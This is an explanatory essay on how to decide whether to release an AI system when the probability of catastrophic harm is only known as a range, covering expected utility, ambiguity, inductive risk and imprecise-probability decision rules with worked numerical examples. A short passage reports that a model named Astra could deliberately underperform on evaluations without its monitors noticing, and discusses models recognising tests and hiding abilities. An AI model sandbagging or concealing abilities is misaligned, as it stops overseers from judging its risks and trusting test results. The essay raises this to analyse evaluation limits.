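# Deciding Whether to Release an AI System When Its Risks Are Only Roughly Known

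## The release decision and why its risk estimates are imprecise

On August 7, 2026, the AI developer OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. The announcement gave no probability that Astra had reached that level or that disaster would follow if it had.

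The developer of a powerful AI system, or a regulator with the power to stop its release, can let everyone use the system, let some people use a restricted version, or hold it back. Release would probably do a lot of good, but it might also do enormous harm. The people deciding often have only a rough range for the chance of that harm, such as between one in ten thousand and one in a few hundred. Decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy and economics, has a standard rule for people who know the relevant probabilities. It has several competing rules for people who have only a range, and these can lead to different decisions about the same system.

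### Options, states and expected utility

An *option* is something the decision-maker can choose, such as releasing the system. A *state* is a way the world might be, such as the system being safe or the system being dangerous, and the decision-maker does not know for certain which state is true. An option and a state together produce an *outcome*, and the *utility* of an outcome is a number that measures how good or bad it is. A *probability* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely a state is, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1.

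The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With two states, and *p* for the probability of danger, it comes to

expected utility = (1 − *p*) × (utility if safe) + *p* × (utility if dangerous).

The standard rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility. For example, if the probability *p* that the system is dangerous is 0.1, an option worth 10 if the system is safe and −50 if it is dangerous has an expected utility of 9 − 5 = 4.

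### Risk and ambiguity

That rule requires a single value of *p*. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described bets on which many people behave as if they had no such value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates these bets with an urn of ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and a winning bet pays 1.

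| Bet | Wins on | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. No single set of probabilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. If *r*, *b* and *y* are the probabilities of the three colours, preferring I to II requires *r* to be greater than *b*. Preferring IV to III requires *b* + *y* to be greater than *r* + *y*, which means *b* must be greater than *r*.

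Bets I and IV involve *risk*, where the outcome is uncertain but the probabilities are known. Bets II and III involve *ambiguity*, where the probabilities themselves are uncertain. Researchers dispute how much the choices prove. The pattern appears in many experiments, though some researchers have found it less often than its fame suggests. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, two economists, attribute it to suspicion. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers a bet probably knows something the other person doesn't, and people bring the same suspicion to the urn. A regulator might be suspicious in the same way of test results that a developer has selected.

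A person can represent the ambiguity by keeping every probability assignment that the evidence allows. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a collection a *credal set*. For the urn, it contains every assignment that gives red 1/3 and divides the remaining 2/3 between blue and yellow. The smallest probability that the set gives to an event is the event's *lower probability*, and the largest is its *upper probability*. For blue, these are 0 and 2/3. The probabilities that the set gives to a single event usually form an interval, as they do here. But intervals can lose information. The intervals for blue and yellow, each from 0 to 2/3, omit the constraint that the two probabilities must add up to 2/3.

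A probability does not show how much evidence supports it. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, illustrates this with two urns that contain only black and white balls. An observer has watched a million draws with replacement from one urn, and half were black. The observer knows nothing more about the other urn. If the observer must give a probability of drawing black, 1/2 is the natural answer for both. But the *weight of evidence*, an idea John Maynard Keynes set out in 1921, is vastly greater for the sampled urn, and many people would rather bet on that one. Expected utility with a single probability gives them no reason for this preference. Hill makes the same point with a doctor whose best guess is that each of two patients has a two-in-three chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. One patient's test results all agree, while the other's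 contradict each other. The standard rule prescribes the same treatment for both, but Hill doubts that it would be unreasonable for the doctor to be more cautious with the second patient.

Defenders of single probabilities reply that their theory does account for the difference, because drawing one more black ball barely changes the 1/2 for the sampled urn but changes the 1/2 for the other urn a good deal. They are right, and this matters when deciding whether to draw a few more balls before betting, but it doesn't affect which urn to bet on now.

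The width of the interval is an unreliable measure of the weight of evidence when the evidence conflicts, although it seems a natural measure and the statistician Peter Walley tentatively suggested it. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, hearing them both adds evidence but leaves the interval wide.

### Why the estimates for AI are imprecise

Actuaries can check a model of flood risk against flood records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, observes that AI risk models cannot be checked this way because the catastrophes they model have not happened and records of near misses are poor.

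*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests a more basic problem than missing frequencies. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to detect it. Some of the harms from advanced AI may be ones that no analyst has imagined, and nobody can give even a range of probabilities for those. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group keep writing detailed catastrophe scenarios while a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates their likelihood and cost. This would identify more of the possible harms, but not all of them. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on the total risk, because they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. If so, even the top of a published interval may be too low.

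Good estimates of the parts can still leave the whole uncertain. Suppose that a disaster requires two failures: the tests miss a dangerous ability, and the safeguards then fail to stop its misuse. Suppose also that each failure has a probability of exactly 0.02. If they are independent, the probability of both is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. If they always occur together it is 0.02, and if they never do it is 0. In general, for failures with probabilities *p* and *q*,

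max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ probability of both ≤ min(*p*, *q*).

If an assessor can, for example, put the probability of the second failure between 0.005 and 0.2 once the first has occurred, the range narrows to between 0.0001 and 0.004. Real risk models have more parts. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has forty-five. Most current risk models assume independence, although a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection.

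Where data are missing, analysts turn to experts, who disagree. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a standing panel estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. The median expert put it at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts over three rounds. On average, those experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between late 2025 and late 2030 if nobody takes additional AI-specific precautions. Much of the gap comes from the questions, since Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. But different questions do not explain every such gap, because a narrower event can receive a much higher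 estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the expert panel's 2% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 with a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for what the institute describes as human extinction within the next few decades.

Saeri and colleagues attach a 95% confidence interval to their figure, from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval concerns the panel's average answer, so its ends are not lower and upper probabilities, and individual experts can differ by much more. Saeri and colleagues caution that their numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, is more critical of single figures for AI catastrophe, treating them as numbers people make up when there are too many considerations to hold in mind.

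Averaging experts' probabilities produces a single number, but it can imply a connection between failures that none of the experts believes in. Suppose one expert gives each of two failures a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both regard the failures as independent. The average of their opinions gives each failure a probability of 1/2 and both together 5/18, but if the failures were independent, the probability of both would be 1/4. Levi advised groups that disagree to keep the set of opinions rather than average them.

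People who agree on all the facts can still report very different probabilities if they define the event differently. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts the chance that a single interaction causes harm with the chance that at least one interaction does so during a year. If each interaction has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm, and there are a billion independent interactions in a year, the chance of at least one harmful interaction that year is about 63%.

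Testing sometimes narrows the range. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September 1, more evaluations had convinced the company that Astra met the Critical threshold. Those evaluations measured an ability, but the chance of a disaster also depends on who gets access, what they want, how well the safeguards hold and how well the targets defend themselves. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat benchmark scores as evidence that a capability exists, but as poor evidence of how likely or how damaging its use would be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to reliably predict what happens in the real world.

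A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that such recognition had become more common over the previous year. When OpenAI released Astra, it disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without its monitors noticing. The evidence came largely from trials in which testers told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI's other evaluations showed Astra keeping to safety restrictions better than its predecessor. But those evaluations are also tests, and a dangerous model that hides its abilities would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. Outside experts cannot easily correct for this because they base their own estimates partly on the same results.

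### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished a system that is either safe or dangerous. The developer has three options: *full release*, *limited release* to selected users under tighter controls, and *withhold*. The best estimate of the probability of danger is 0.0004, or one in 2,500, but the evidence is consistent with any probability from 0.0001 to 0.004. The table gives the utility of each outcome, followed by the expected utility of each option at the low end of this range, the best estimate and the high end.

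| Option | If safe | If dangerous | At 0.0001 | At 0.0004 | At 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +10 | −10,000 | 8.999 | 5.996 | −30.040 |
| Limited release | +6 | −1,000 | 5.899 | 5.598 | 1.976 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the best estimate, full release comes to 0.9996 × 10 − 0.0004 × 10,000 = 5.996. Limited release comes to 0.9996 × 6 − 0.0004 × 1,000, or about 5.598, so expected utility narrowly favours full release. The two are equal when

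10 − 10,010*p* = 6 − 1,006*p*,

which gives *p* = 4/9,004, or about 0.000444. Above that, limited release is better. An increase of about a ninth in the best estimate is enough to reverse the recommendation, and the interval runs from a quarter of the best estimate to ten times it. None of the methods described above can resolve a difference as small as a ninth.

The example is greatly simplified. Real systems come in more than two kinds, and the utilities are guesses as well. Setting the utilities of withholding to zero means assuming that delay has no downside and that no competitor releases something worse in the meantime.

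### Two ways for the stakes to rise

Many people think that a developer should need better evidence of safety when more is at stake. That can mean two different things.

The *loss ratio* is the loss from releasing a dangerous system divided by the benefit from releasing a safe one. It is 1,000 for full release and about 167 for limited release. If both losses become ten times worse, −100,000 for full release and −10,000 for limited release, while the benefits stay the same, then full release beats limited release only if the probability of danger is below about 0.0000444. That is one in 22,500, down from one in 2,250. This roughly tenfold drop in the threshold follows from ordinary expected utility, without any special rule for high stakes.

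Suppose instead that the system will reach a thousand times as many people, and that every gain and loss in the table is a thousand times larger. This changes the *scale of the stakes* but not the loss ratio. At the best estimate, the expected utilities are now about 5,996 and 5,598, and the switch still comes at 0.000444. Someone who maximises expected utility will ask for no more evidence than before, provided that the utilities grow in proportion. (A thousand times as many deaths might be more than a thousand times as bad.) Hill's theory starts from the maxim that a belief needs more confidence to guide a higher-stakes decision, and it allows someone to ask for more evidence even when the proportions stay fixed.

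## How much evidence expected-utility maximisation requires

For someone who maximises expected utility, releasing a system is worthwhile as long as the probability of danger stays below a threshold, and the possible gain and loss fix that threshold. Take the choice between full release and withholding. Let *B* be the benefit if the system is safe, *L* the loss if it is dangerous and *p* the probability of danger. Withholding is worth 0, and full release is worth

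(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*.

This is above 0 when

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

In the example, *B* is 10 and *L* is 10,000, so the threshold is 10/10,010, or about 0.001. The best estimate, 0.0004, is well below the threshold, but the top of the range, 0.004, is about four times the threshold.

The formula works for any two options if *B* and *L* stand for the differences between them. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), notes that a choice between two acts depends only on how such differences compare. Full release gains 4 more than limited release if the system is safe and loses 9,000 more if it is dangerous, which gives the switching point of 4/9,004, or 0.000444, found earlier. Limited release beats withholding if the probability of danger is below 6/1,006, or about 0.006. With all three options open, the developer should choose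 full release below 0.000444, limited release between 0.000444 and 0.006, and withholding above 0.006. The threshold of 0.001 matters only if the developer cannot restrict access, for example because it plans to let anyone download the model.

### From the threshold to the test results

Odds make it easier to see what the threshold means for testing. The odds of danger are the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety, and full release beats withholding when they are below *B*/*L*, here 1 to 1,000. Test results change the odds through the *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the result is if the system is dangerous, divided by how probable it is if the system is safe. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio below 1 is evidence of safety. The results therefore justify release only if

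likelihood ratio ≤ (*B*/*L*) ÷ (prior odds of danger).

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same rule for tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. Kaur considers a regulator who initially thinks the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and who regards releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To justify release, a clean result must be at most a hundredth as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. That can require from about nine hundred test prompts to more than ninety thousand, depending on how rare the harmful behaviour is.

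The loss ratio in the example is 1,000, so a developer who starts from even odds needs a likelihood ratio of 0.001 or less. If the loss is ten times larger and the benefit stays the same, the developer needs a likelihood ratio of 0.0001 or less. The table gives the highest acceptable likelihood ratio for this and other starting points.

| Probability of danger before the test | Loss of 10,000 | Loss of 100,000 |
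|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.004 | 0.249 | 0.0249 |
| 0.0004 | 2.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.0001 | 10.0 | 1.00 |

A developer who initially puts the probability that a system is dangerous at 0.0004, and faces a loss of 10,000 if it is, needs no further evidence to justify full release. Full release would still be better than withholding even after a mildly worrying test result, one twice as probable from a dangerous system as from a safe one. If the loss is 100,000, the developer needs a result at least four times as probable from a safe system as from a dangerous one.

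The extra evidence may require little additional testing. Suppose tests come in independent batches, and a safe system is ten times as likely as a dangerous one to pass each batch. Starting from even odds, three passes are enough to justify release when the possible loss is 10,000, and four are enough when it is 100,000. But if a dangerous system can recognise the tests and hide its abilities, one that has passed three batches will probably pass the fourth, so the fourth result adds almost no evidence.

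The starting probability matters at least as much as the loss. Someone who starts at 0.5 needs evidence about 250 times as strong as someone who starts at 0.004 does. So two people can agree on the utilities and on how informative a test was, and still disagree about whether to release the system.

### Scale and weight of evidence

Multiplying every utility by 1,000, as in the earlier example, leaves *B*/*L* at 1/1,000, so the required likelihood ratios stay the same too.

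Expected utility can explain why a person might sensibly accept a small bet but refuse a larger one at the same odds. Jeffrey imagines someone who is four times as confident that the ice on a lake will bear a skater as that it will not. Betting $1 on the ice at even stakes is a good bet for that person, but betting $1,000 is not if the person has only moderate means, because losing $1,000 would hurt more than four times as much as winning $1,000 would help. The dollars grow in proportion, but the utilities do not. The harm from a much wider deployment can also outgrow the benefit, since a disaster that strikes every country at once leaves nobody outside it to send help.

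Hill rejects the invariance as a requirement of rationality, even when utility is proportional to money. Suppose someone knows only that at least 10 of the 100 balls in an urn are black and at least 20 are white. Hill thinks this person may reasonably pay well over 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 on black, yet refuse to pay more than $100,000 for one that returns $1 million. If utility is proportional to money, expected utility with a single probability requires the highest acceptable price to be the same fraction of the prize in both cases.

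As with the sampled and unsampled urns, the weight of evidence makes no difference to expected utility when the choice is simply whether to release now. Imagine two developers who both put the probability of danger at 0.0004. The first has a long record of similar systems to go on. The second has two theories about how the system works and no such record. On one theory, which this developer thinks 90% likely, the system cannot be dangerous. On the other, the probability of danger is 0.004. Full release is worth 10 on the first theory and −30.04 on the second, so its expected utility is

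0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30.04) = 5.996,

exactly what it is for the first developer. This will happen whenever the average probability is 0.0004, because the expected utility of release falls in a straight line as the probability of danger rises. The two developers must therefore choose alike, unless they can buy more evidence before deciding, which might be worth much more to the second.

### Whether scientists should decide what counts as safe

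To call a system safe enough, someone has to supply *B* and *L*, and those are value judgements. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists should make such judgements. Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), says that they cannot avoid it. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever thought about it in terms of probability.

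Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) traces the term to Carl Hempel.

Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis that the batch is free of virus, the doctor gets bad advice, and if the scientist rejects it, the vet gets bad advice. Using the strictest standard for everyone doesn't help, because it is too strict for anyone with less at stake. Jeffrey wants the scientist to report a probability instead and let the doctor and the vet apply their own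 utilities.

A single verdict on an AI system has the same problem. Suppose the probability that the system is dangerous is 0.002, which is low enough to make limited release better than withholding it, but too high to make full release better than withholding it. Calling the system "safe" would mislead someone deciding on full release, whereas the probability can be used for both decisions.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability as *p* means accepting the hypothesis that it is *p*, so the scientist still has to decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. His answer is right about belief, since a person can be 99% confident of something without first accepting a statement about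 their own confidence. It is less convincing about reports, because an evaluator who is torn between 0.0009 and 0.0011 has to write something down, and in the example one of those numbers leads to full release and the other to withholding.

Douglas applies the argument to the work scientists do before they report results. Her main case is a 1978 study in which pathologists looked for tumours in liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial pollutant. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Counting doubtful slides as healthy makes dioxin look less dangerous and can lead to weak regulation, while counting them as cancerous can lead to needless regulation. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* (2007), Douglas reports that Maine regulators relaxed water-quality standards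 on the basis of a re-examination that industry had paid for. She finds similar choices in setting the level of statistical significance, which trades false alarms against missed dangers, and in deciding whether to assume that small doses are harmless.

People who grade the answers of AI models face the same problem as the pathologists. Kaur notes that a stricter grader, who flags borderline answers, will find a higher rate of harm in the same model. Suppose two out of 1,000 answers are clearly harmful and eight are borderline. The measured rate is 0.2% if the grader counts the borderline answers as harmless and 1% if the grader counts them as harmful. The grader could avoid the choice by reporting both figures, which is a good defence of Jeffrey's position in this simple case, but the report would then give a range rather than a single rate.

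Douglas also argues against leaving outsiders to weigh the consequences of error, because often only the scientists know where an error might lie. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, a few theoretical physicists realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe worked out that the chance was negligible. Hardly anyone outside the project could have thought of the danger, let alone checked it. Likewise, the people who build a safety test are often the only ones who know which shortcuts they took.

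Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence someone should demand for a claim, but not to take the place of evidence, because wanting a claim to be true is no reason to believe it. A developer may accept a higher probability of danger from a system that would save many lives, but this benefit does not make the system less likely to be dangerous.

### Reporting a probability that is only a range

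Jeffrey knew that in some cases no one can justify a numerical probability. For such cases, he discussed the statistician Abraham Wald's *minimax* rule, which means choosing the policy whose worst expected loss is smallest. Jeffrey thought it far too pessimistic as a general rule. He granted that the greatest caution is sometimes wise, but said philosophers had no account of when.

His proposal still partly works, because a scientist can report that the probability of danger lies between 0.0001 and 0.004 without adding a verdict. But the threshold for choosing between full release and withholding is about 0.001, which is inside that range, so even a developer who is certain about *B* and *L* cannot tell from this report which option has the higher expected utility.

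The assessor also had to choose the ends of the range. The upper end of 0.004 came from multiplying a 0.02 chance that the tests miss a dangerous ability by a chance of at most 0.2 that the safeguards then fail. If the assessor had set the second figure at no more than 0.04, the upper end would be 0.0008, and full release would beat withholding throughout the range. The evidence may not settle which limit is right. Reporting a range from 0 to 1 would avoid error but be useless. Choosing a narrower range means weighing the harm of leaving out the truth against the harm of a range too wide to guide a decision, and Rudner's argument applies to that choice as it did to the original hypothesis.

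The assessor can do better by reporting the assumption along with the range. The developer can then work out that full release beats withholding throughout the range only if the safeguards' chance of failing is below about 0.05, and can ask whether anyone has good reason to believe it is. This becomes much harder with dozens of assumptions, and for some of them nobody knows how large the error might be. Douglas gives the example of studies that take causes of death from death certificates, which are unreliable for certain rare cancers, though how unreliable is poorly known.

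*Making Uncertainties Explicit*, a chapter on Jeffrey's proposal, defends it for cases where the choice of methods adds little uncertainty and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate the reports. According to the chapter, climate science does not meet these conditions. AI release decisions look worse on both counts, because a single assumption can move the estimate across the threshold and the developer that produces the estimate often stands to profit from release.

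Advisers may also have little control over the form of their reports. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy-makers, partly by generalising his assumption about how they must communicate their results. For example, an evaluator who has to state whether a model has reached a capability threshold must turn a range of opinion into a yes or a no.

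Jeffrey's aim still has merit. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’*, argues that scientists should minimise the influence of outside values when they accept or reject claims, even if they cannot exclude it. One traditional reason for keeping values out is respect for the autonomy of the people who use the results, and that reason is strong here. Members of the public who bear the risk of a release may not share the developer's view of what is worth risking, and they cannot object to a value judgement hidden inside a probability.

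### Stakes and knowledge

Some epistemologists go further than Rudner and hold that the stakes affect what a person *knows*, a view called *pragmatic encroachment*. Suppose someone remembers that a bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. That may be enough for them to know that it will be open this Saturday if little depends on it, but not if they will lose their house unless they make a payment that day. On this view, a developer could know that a system is safe when considering a small trial but not when considering a worldwide release, even with the same evidence.

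Expected utility can account for the extra caution in both cases without changing the probability, because a larger potential loss relative to the benefit lowers the threshold for acting. A more radical possibility is that the stakes should change the degree of belief itself. Hill cites the philosopher Armendt, who has discussed whether beliefs are sensitive to stakes in this way. An expected-utility maximiser who raised the probability of danger because the possible loss was large would count that loss twice, because the utilities already include it.

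Treating what one knows as certain can also lead to the wrong choice. If the probability of danger were 0.0005, many people would say they knew the system was safe. A developer who then ignored the danger would value full release at 10 and limited release at 6, and so would prefer full release. With the danger included, limited release is better, because its expected value is 5.497 and that of full release is 4.995.

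## Rules for choosing when the probability is an interval

Maximising expected utility doesn't settle what to do when the probability of danger lies somewhere between 0.0001 and 0.004, because limited release has higher expected utility than full release only when that probability exceeds 0.000444. The developer could pick one probability from the range, but that choice would then determine the decision. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, regards any such choice as arbitrary when the evidence supports only the range. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed rules that use the whole credal set instead. Below, EU(*a*, *p*) is the expected utility of option *a* when the probability of danger is *p*, which can take any value in the credal set.

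### Rules that give each option a score

*Γ-maximin* scores an option by its lowest expected utility over the credal set, and the decision-maker chooses the option with the highest score:

score of *a* = min EU(*a*, *p*).

The scores are −30.04 for full release, 1.976 for limited release and 0 for withholding, so the developer chooses limited release. Troffaes compares the rule to a game against an opponent who picks the probability that hurts the player most. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms in 1989. Wald's minimax rule, which Jeffrey found too pessimistic, is the special case where the credal set contains every probability from 0 to 1. The scores would then be −10,000, −1,000 and 0, so the developer would withhold the system.

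The optimistic counterpart, *Γ-maximax*, ranks options by their highest expected utility instead of their lowest. It ranks full release (at most 8.999) above limited release (at most 5.899).

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism for people who know nothing about the probabilities. Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, considers a version for credal sets:

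score of *a* = α × min EU(*a*, *p*) + (1 − α) × max EU(*a*, *p*).

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures pessimism. At α = 0.5, full release scores −10.521 and limited release scores 3.938. The developer would choose full release only if it were very optimistic, with α below about 0.088.

*Minimax regret* depends on how far each option might fall short of the best one available:

regret of *a* at *p* = (highest expected utility of any option at *p*) − EU(*a*, *p*).

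The developer chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one. If *p* is 0.004, limited release is best, and full release falls short by 1.976 + 30.040 = 32.016. If *p* is 0.0001, full release is best, limited release falls short by 3.100, and withholding falls short by 8.999. These three shortfalls are the options' largest regrets, so the developer chooses limited release, which has the smallest.

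In this example, some of the rules amount to expected utility with a single probability. Full release and limited release both do best at the low end of the range and worst at the high end. Γ-maximin therefore leads to the same choice as using a probability of 0.004, and the even Hurwicz mixture leads to the same choice as using the midpoint, 0.00205. This would no longer hold if withholding did the most harm when the system was safe, because the worst probability would then differ between options.

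### Rules that only remove options

*Interval dominance* removes an option if its highest expected utility is below another option's lowest expected utility. The philosopher Henry Kyburg discussed a version of it in 1983. Withholding is always worth 0 and limited release is worth at least 1.976, so the developer can rule out withholding. The ranges for full release and limited release overlap, so both remain.

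This test can leave in an option that is worse than another at every probability in the range. Suppose the developer could also delay full release for a few weeks, which is worth 9 if the system is safe and −9,900 if it is dangerous. Immediate full release is better by 1 − 101*p*, which is positive throughout the range. But the delayed version could be worth as much as 8.009, which is above 1.976, so interval dominance does not remove it. The test compares the worst case for one option with the best case for another, even though both options face the same probability.

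*Maximality* corrects this by comparing the options at each probability in turn. It removes *a* if there is a single alternative *b* such that

EU(*b*, *p*) > EU(*a*, *p*) for every *p* in the credal set.

The idea of choosing an option that no alternative beats, even when some options cannot be ranked, owes much to the economist Amartya Sen. Walley applied it to credal sets in a 1991 book. The delayed release fails this test because immediate full release beats it at every probability in the interval.

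*E-admissibility*, which Levi proposed in 1974, is stricter. It permits *a* only if there is at least one *p* in the credal set such that

EU(*a*, *p*) ≥ EU(*b*, *p*) for every alternative *b*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a credal set to a committee whose members each hold one of the probabilities in the set. Maximality rejects an option only if every member prefers the same alternative to it. E-admissibility rejects any option that no member ranks first or tied for first.

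| Rule | Full release | Limited release | Withhold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin: lowest expected utility | −30.040 | 1.976 | 0 | limited release |
| Γ-maximax: highest expected utility | 8.999 | 5.899 | 0 | full release |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | −10.521 | 3.938 | 0 | limited release |
| Minimax regret: largest regret | 32.016 | 3.100 | 8.999 | limited release |
| Interval dominance | permissible | permissible | ruled out | full or limited |
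| Maximality | permissible | permissible | ruled out | full or limited |
| E-admissibility | permissible | permissible | ruled out | full or limited |

The scoring rules give an answer however little the developer knows. Under interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility, shrinking the credal set can rule out options but, as Troffaes points out, never makes new ones permissible. If tests narrowed the probability range to between 0.0001 and 0.0004, all three rules would exclude limited release. Γ-maximin can make a new option permissible, and after the same tests a developer using it would switch from limited release to full release.

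Two permissible options need not be equally good. If limited release became worth 6.5 rather than 6 in the safe state, a developer who had thought limited and full release equally good would now prefer limited release. Under maximality or E-admissibility, full release would still be permissible, because it would still be better at a probability of 0.0001. Bradley compares such rules to a vegetarian crossing off the meat dishes on a menu. The vegetarian might still like some of the remaining dishes much more than others.

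### A staged release

Maximality and E-admissibility agree about the three original options, but they can disagree when there are more. Suppose the developer could also make a *staged release* to successively larger groups of users, worth 7.5 if the system is safe and −5,000 if it is dangerous. Its expected utility is

7.5 − 5,007.5*p*.

Staged release beats full release if *p* is above about 0.00050, limited release if *p* is below about 0.000375, and withholding if *p* is below about 0.0015. No single alternative beats it throughout the range, so it is maximal. But it is never E-admissible, because *p* cannot be both above 0.00050 and below 0.000375, so at every value of *p*, full release or limited release is better.

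The developer could do better by choosing between full release and limited release at random. If full release has a 40% chance, the lottery is worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6 if the system is safe,

0.4 × (−10,000) + 0.6 × (−1,000) = −4,600 if it is dangerous.

Both figures are better than those for staged release. With a 37.5% chance of full release, the lottery would equal staged release in the safe state, at 7.5, and its value of −4,375 in the dangerous state would be better than that of staged release. Any chance between 37.5% and about 44.4% makes the lottery better in both states.

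Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that if an option is not best under any probability in the credal set, some lottery over the options that are best under at least one of those probabilities beats it under all of them. This holds for any convex credal set that includes its boundary, such as an interval with its endpoints. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore permit the same choices when every lottery over the options is available.

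Bradley nevertheless prefers maximality. It is odd to reject staged release because the lottery would have been better when the lottery is not among the developer's four options. Bradley also objects that E-admissibility makes the status of an option depend on what else is available. Staged release is E-admissible if the only alternative is full release or if the only alternative is limited release, but not if both are available. A defender of E-admissibility can answer that, with both available, no probability the developer takes seriously would justify a staged release.

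Bradley's first argument may be weaker for a company than for a regulator. A company can easily pick a random number, but a regulator may have to justify its decision with something other than a random draw. The lottery is also better only on average, because it has a 40% chance of ending in full release, which would do twice as much harm as staged release if the system were dangerous.

Γ-maximin sometimes selects an option that is not E-admissible. Schervish and colleagues give an example with two states, where the probability of the first lies between 0.25 and 0.75. One option gives a utility of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, another does the reverse, and a third gives 0.4 in both. Γ-maximin selects the third option, because the other two could each have an expected utility as low as 0.25. But whatever the probability is, one of those two has an expected utility of at least 0.5,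 so the third option is not E-admissible. Anyone able to toss a fair coin to choose between the first two would also do better than 0.4, because the toss gives an expected utility of 0.5 in either state.

### Objections to the scoring rules

The main complaint about Γ-maximin is that it ignores every probability except the worst. Suppose one more expert persuades the developer to extend the range to 0.007. The lowest expected utility of limited release falls to −1.042, so the developer must withhold the system. The best estimate may still be 0.0004, at which limited release has an expected utility of about 5.6.

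One reply is that the developer should have included 0.007 in the credal set only with good reason. If the evidence does not rule out that probability, it also does not rule out that limited release would do more harm than good. Troffaes considers the rule appropriate for people interested only in the most pessimistic solution. The rule is easier to defend when attackers are looking for the system's weaknesses, because the developer then does face an opponent. But it makes the decision depend heavily on the upper probability, which is often the number assessors can least defend. Some theories avoid a fixed upper probability by letting the width of the set vary with the stakes.

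The Hurwicz mixture is less extreme but requires a value for α, which the evidence about the system cannot determine. Like Γ-maximin and Γ-maximax, it can also fail to prefer the better of two options because it considers only the lowest and highest expected payoffs of each. Bradley imagines a coin of completely unknown bias and two bets. One pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and the other pays £1 only if the next ten tosses all land heads. The first bet is better unless the coin is certain to land heads or certain to land tails, when the two are equal. Yet the expected payoff of each bet ranges from £0 to £1, so any rule that uses only the ends of this range must treat them as equally good. If the ten-heads bet also paid an extra penny whatever happened, Γ-maximin would favour it.

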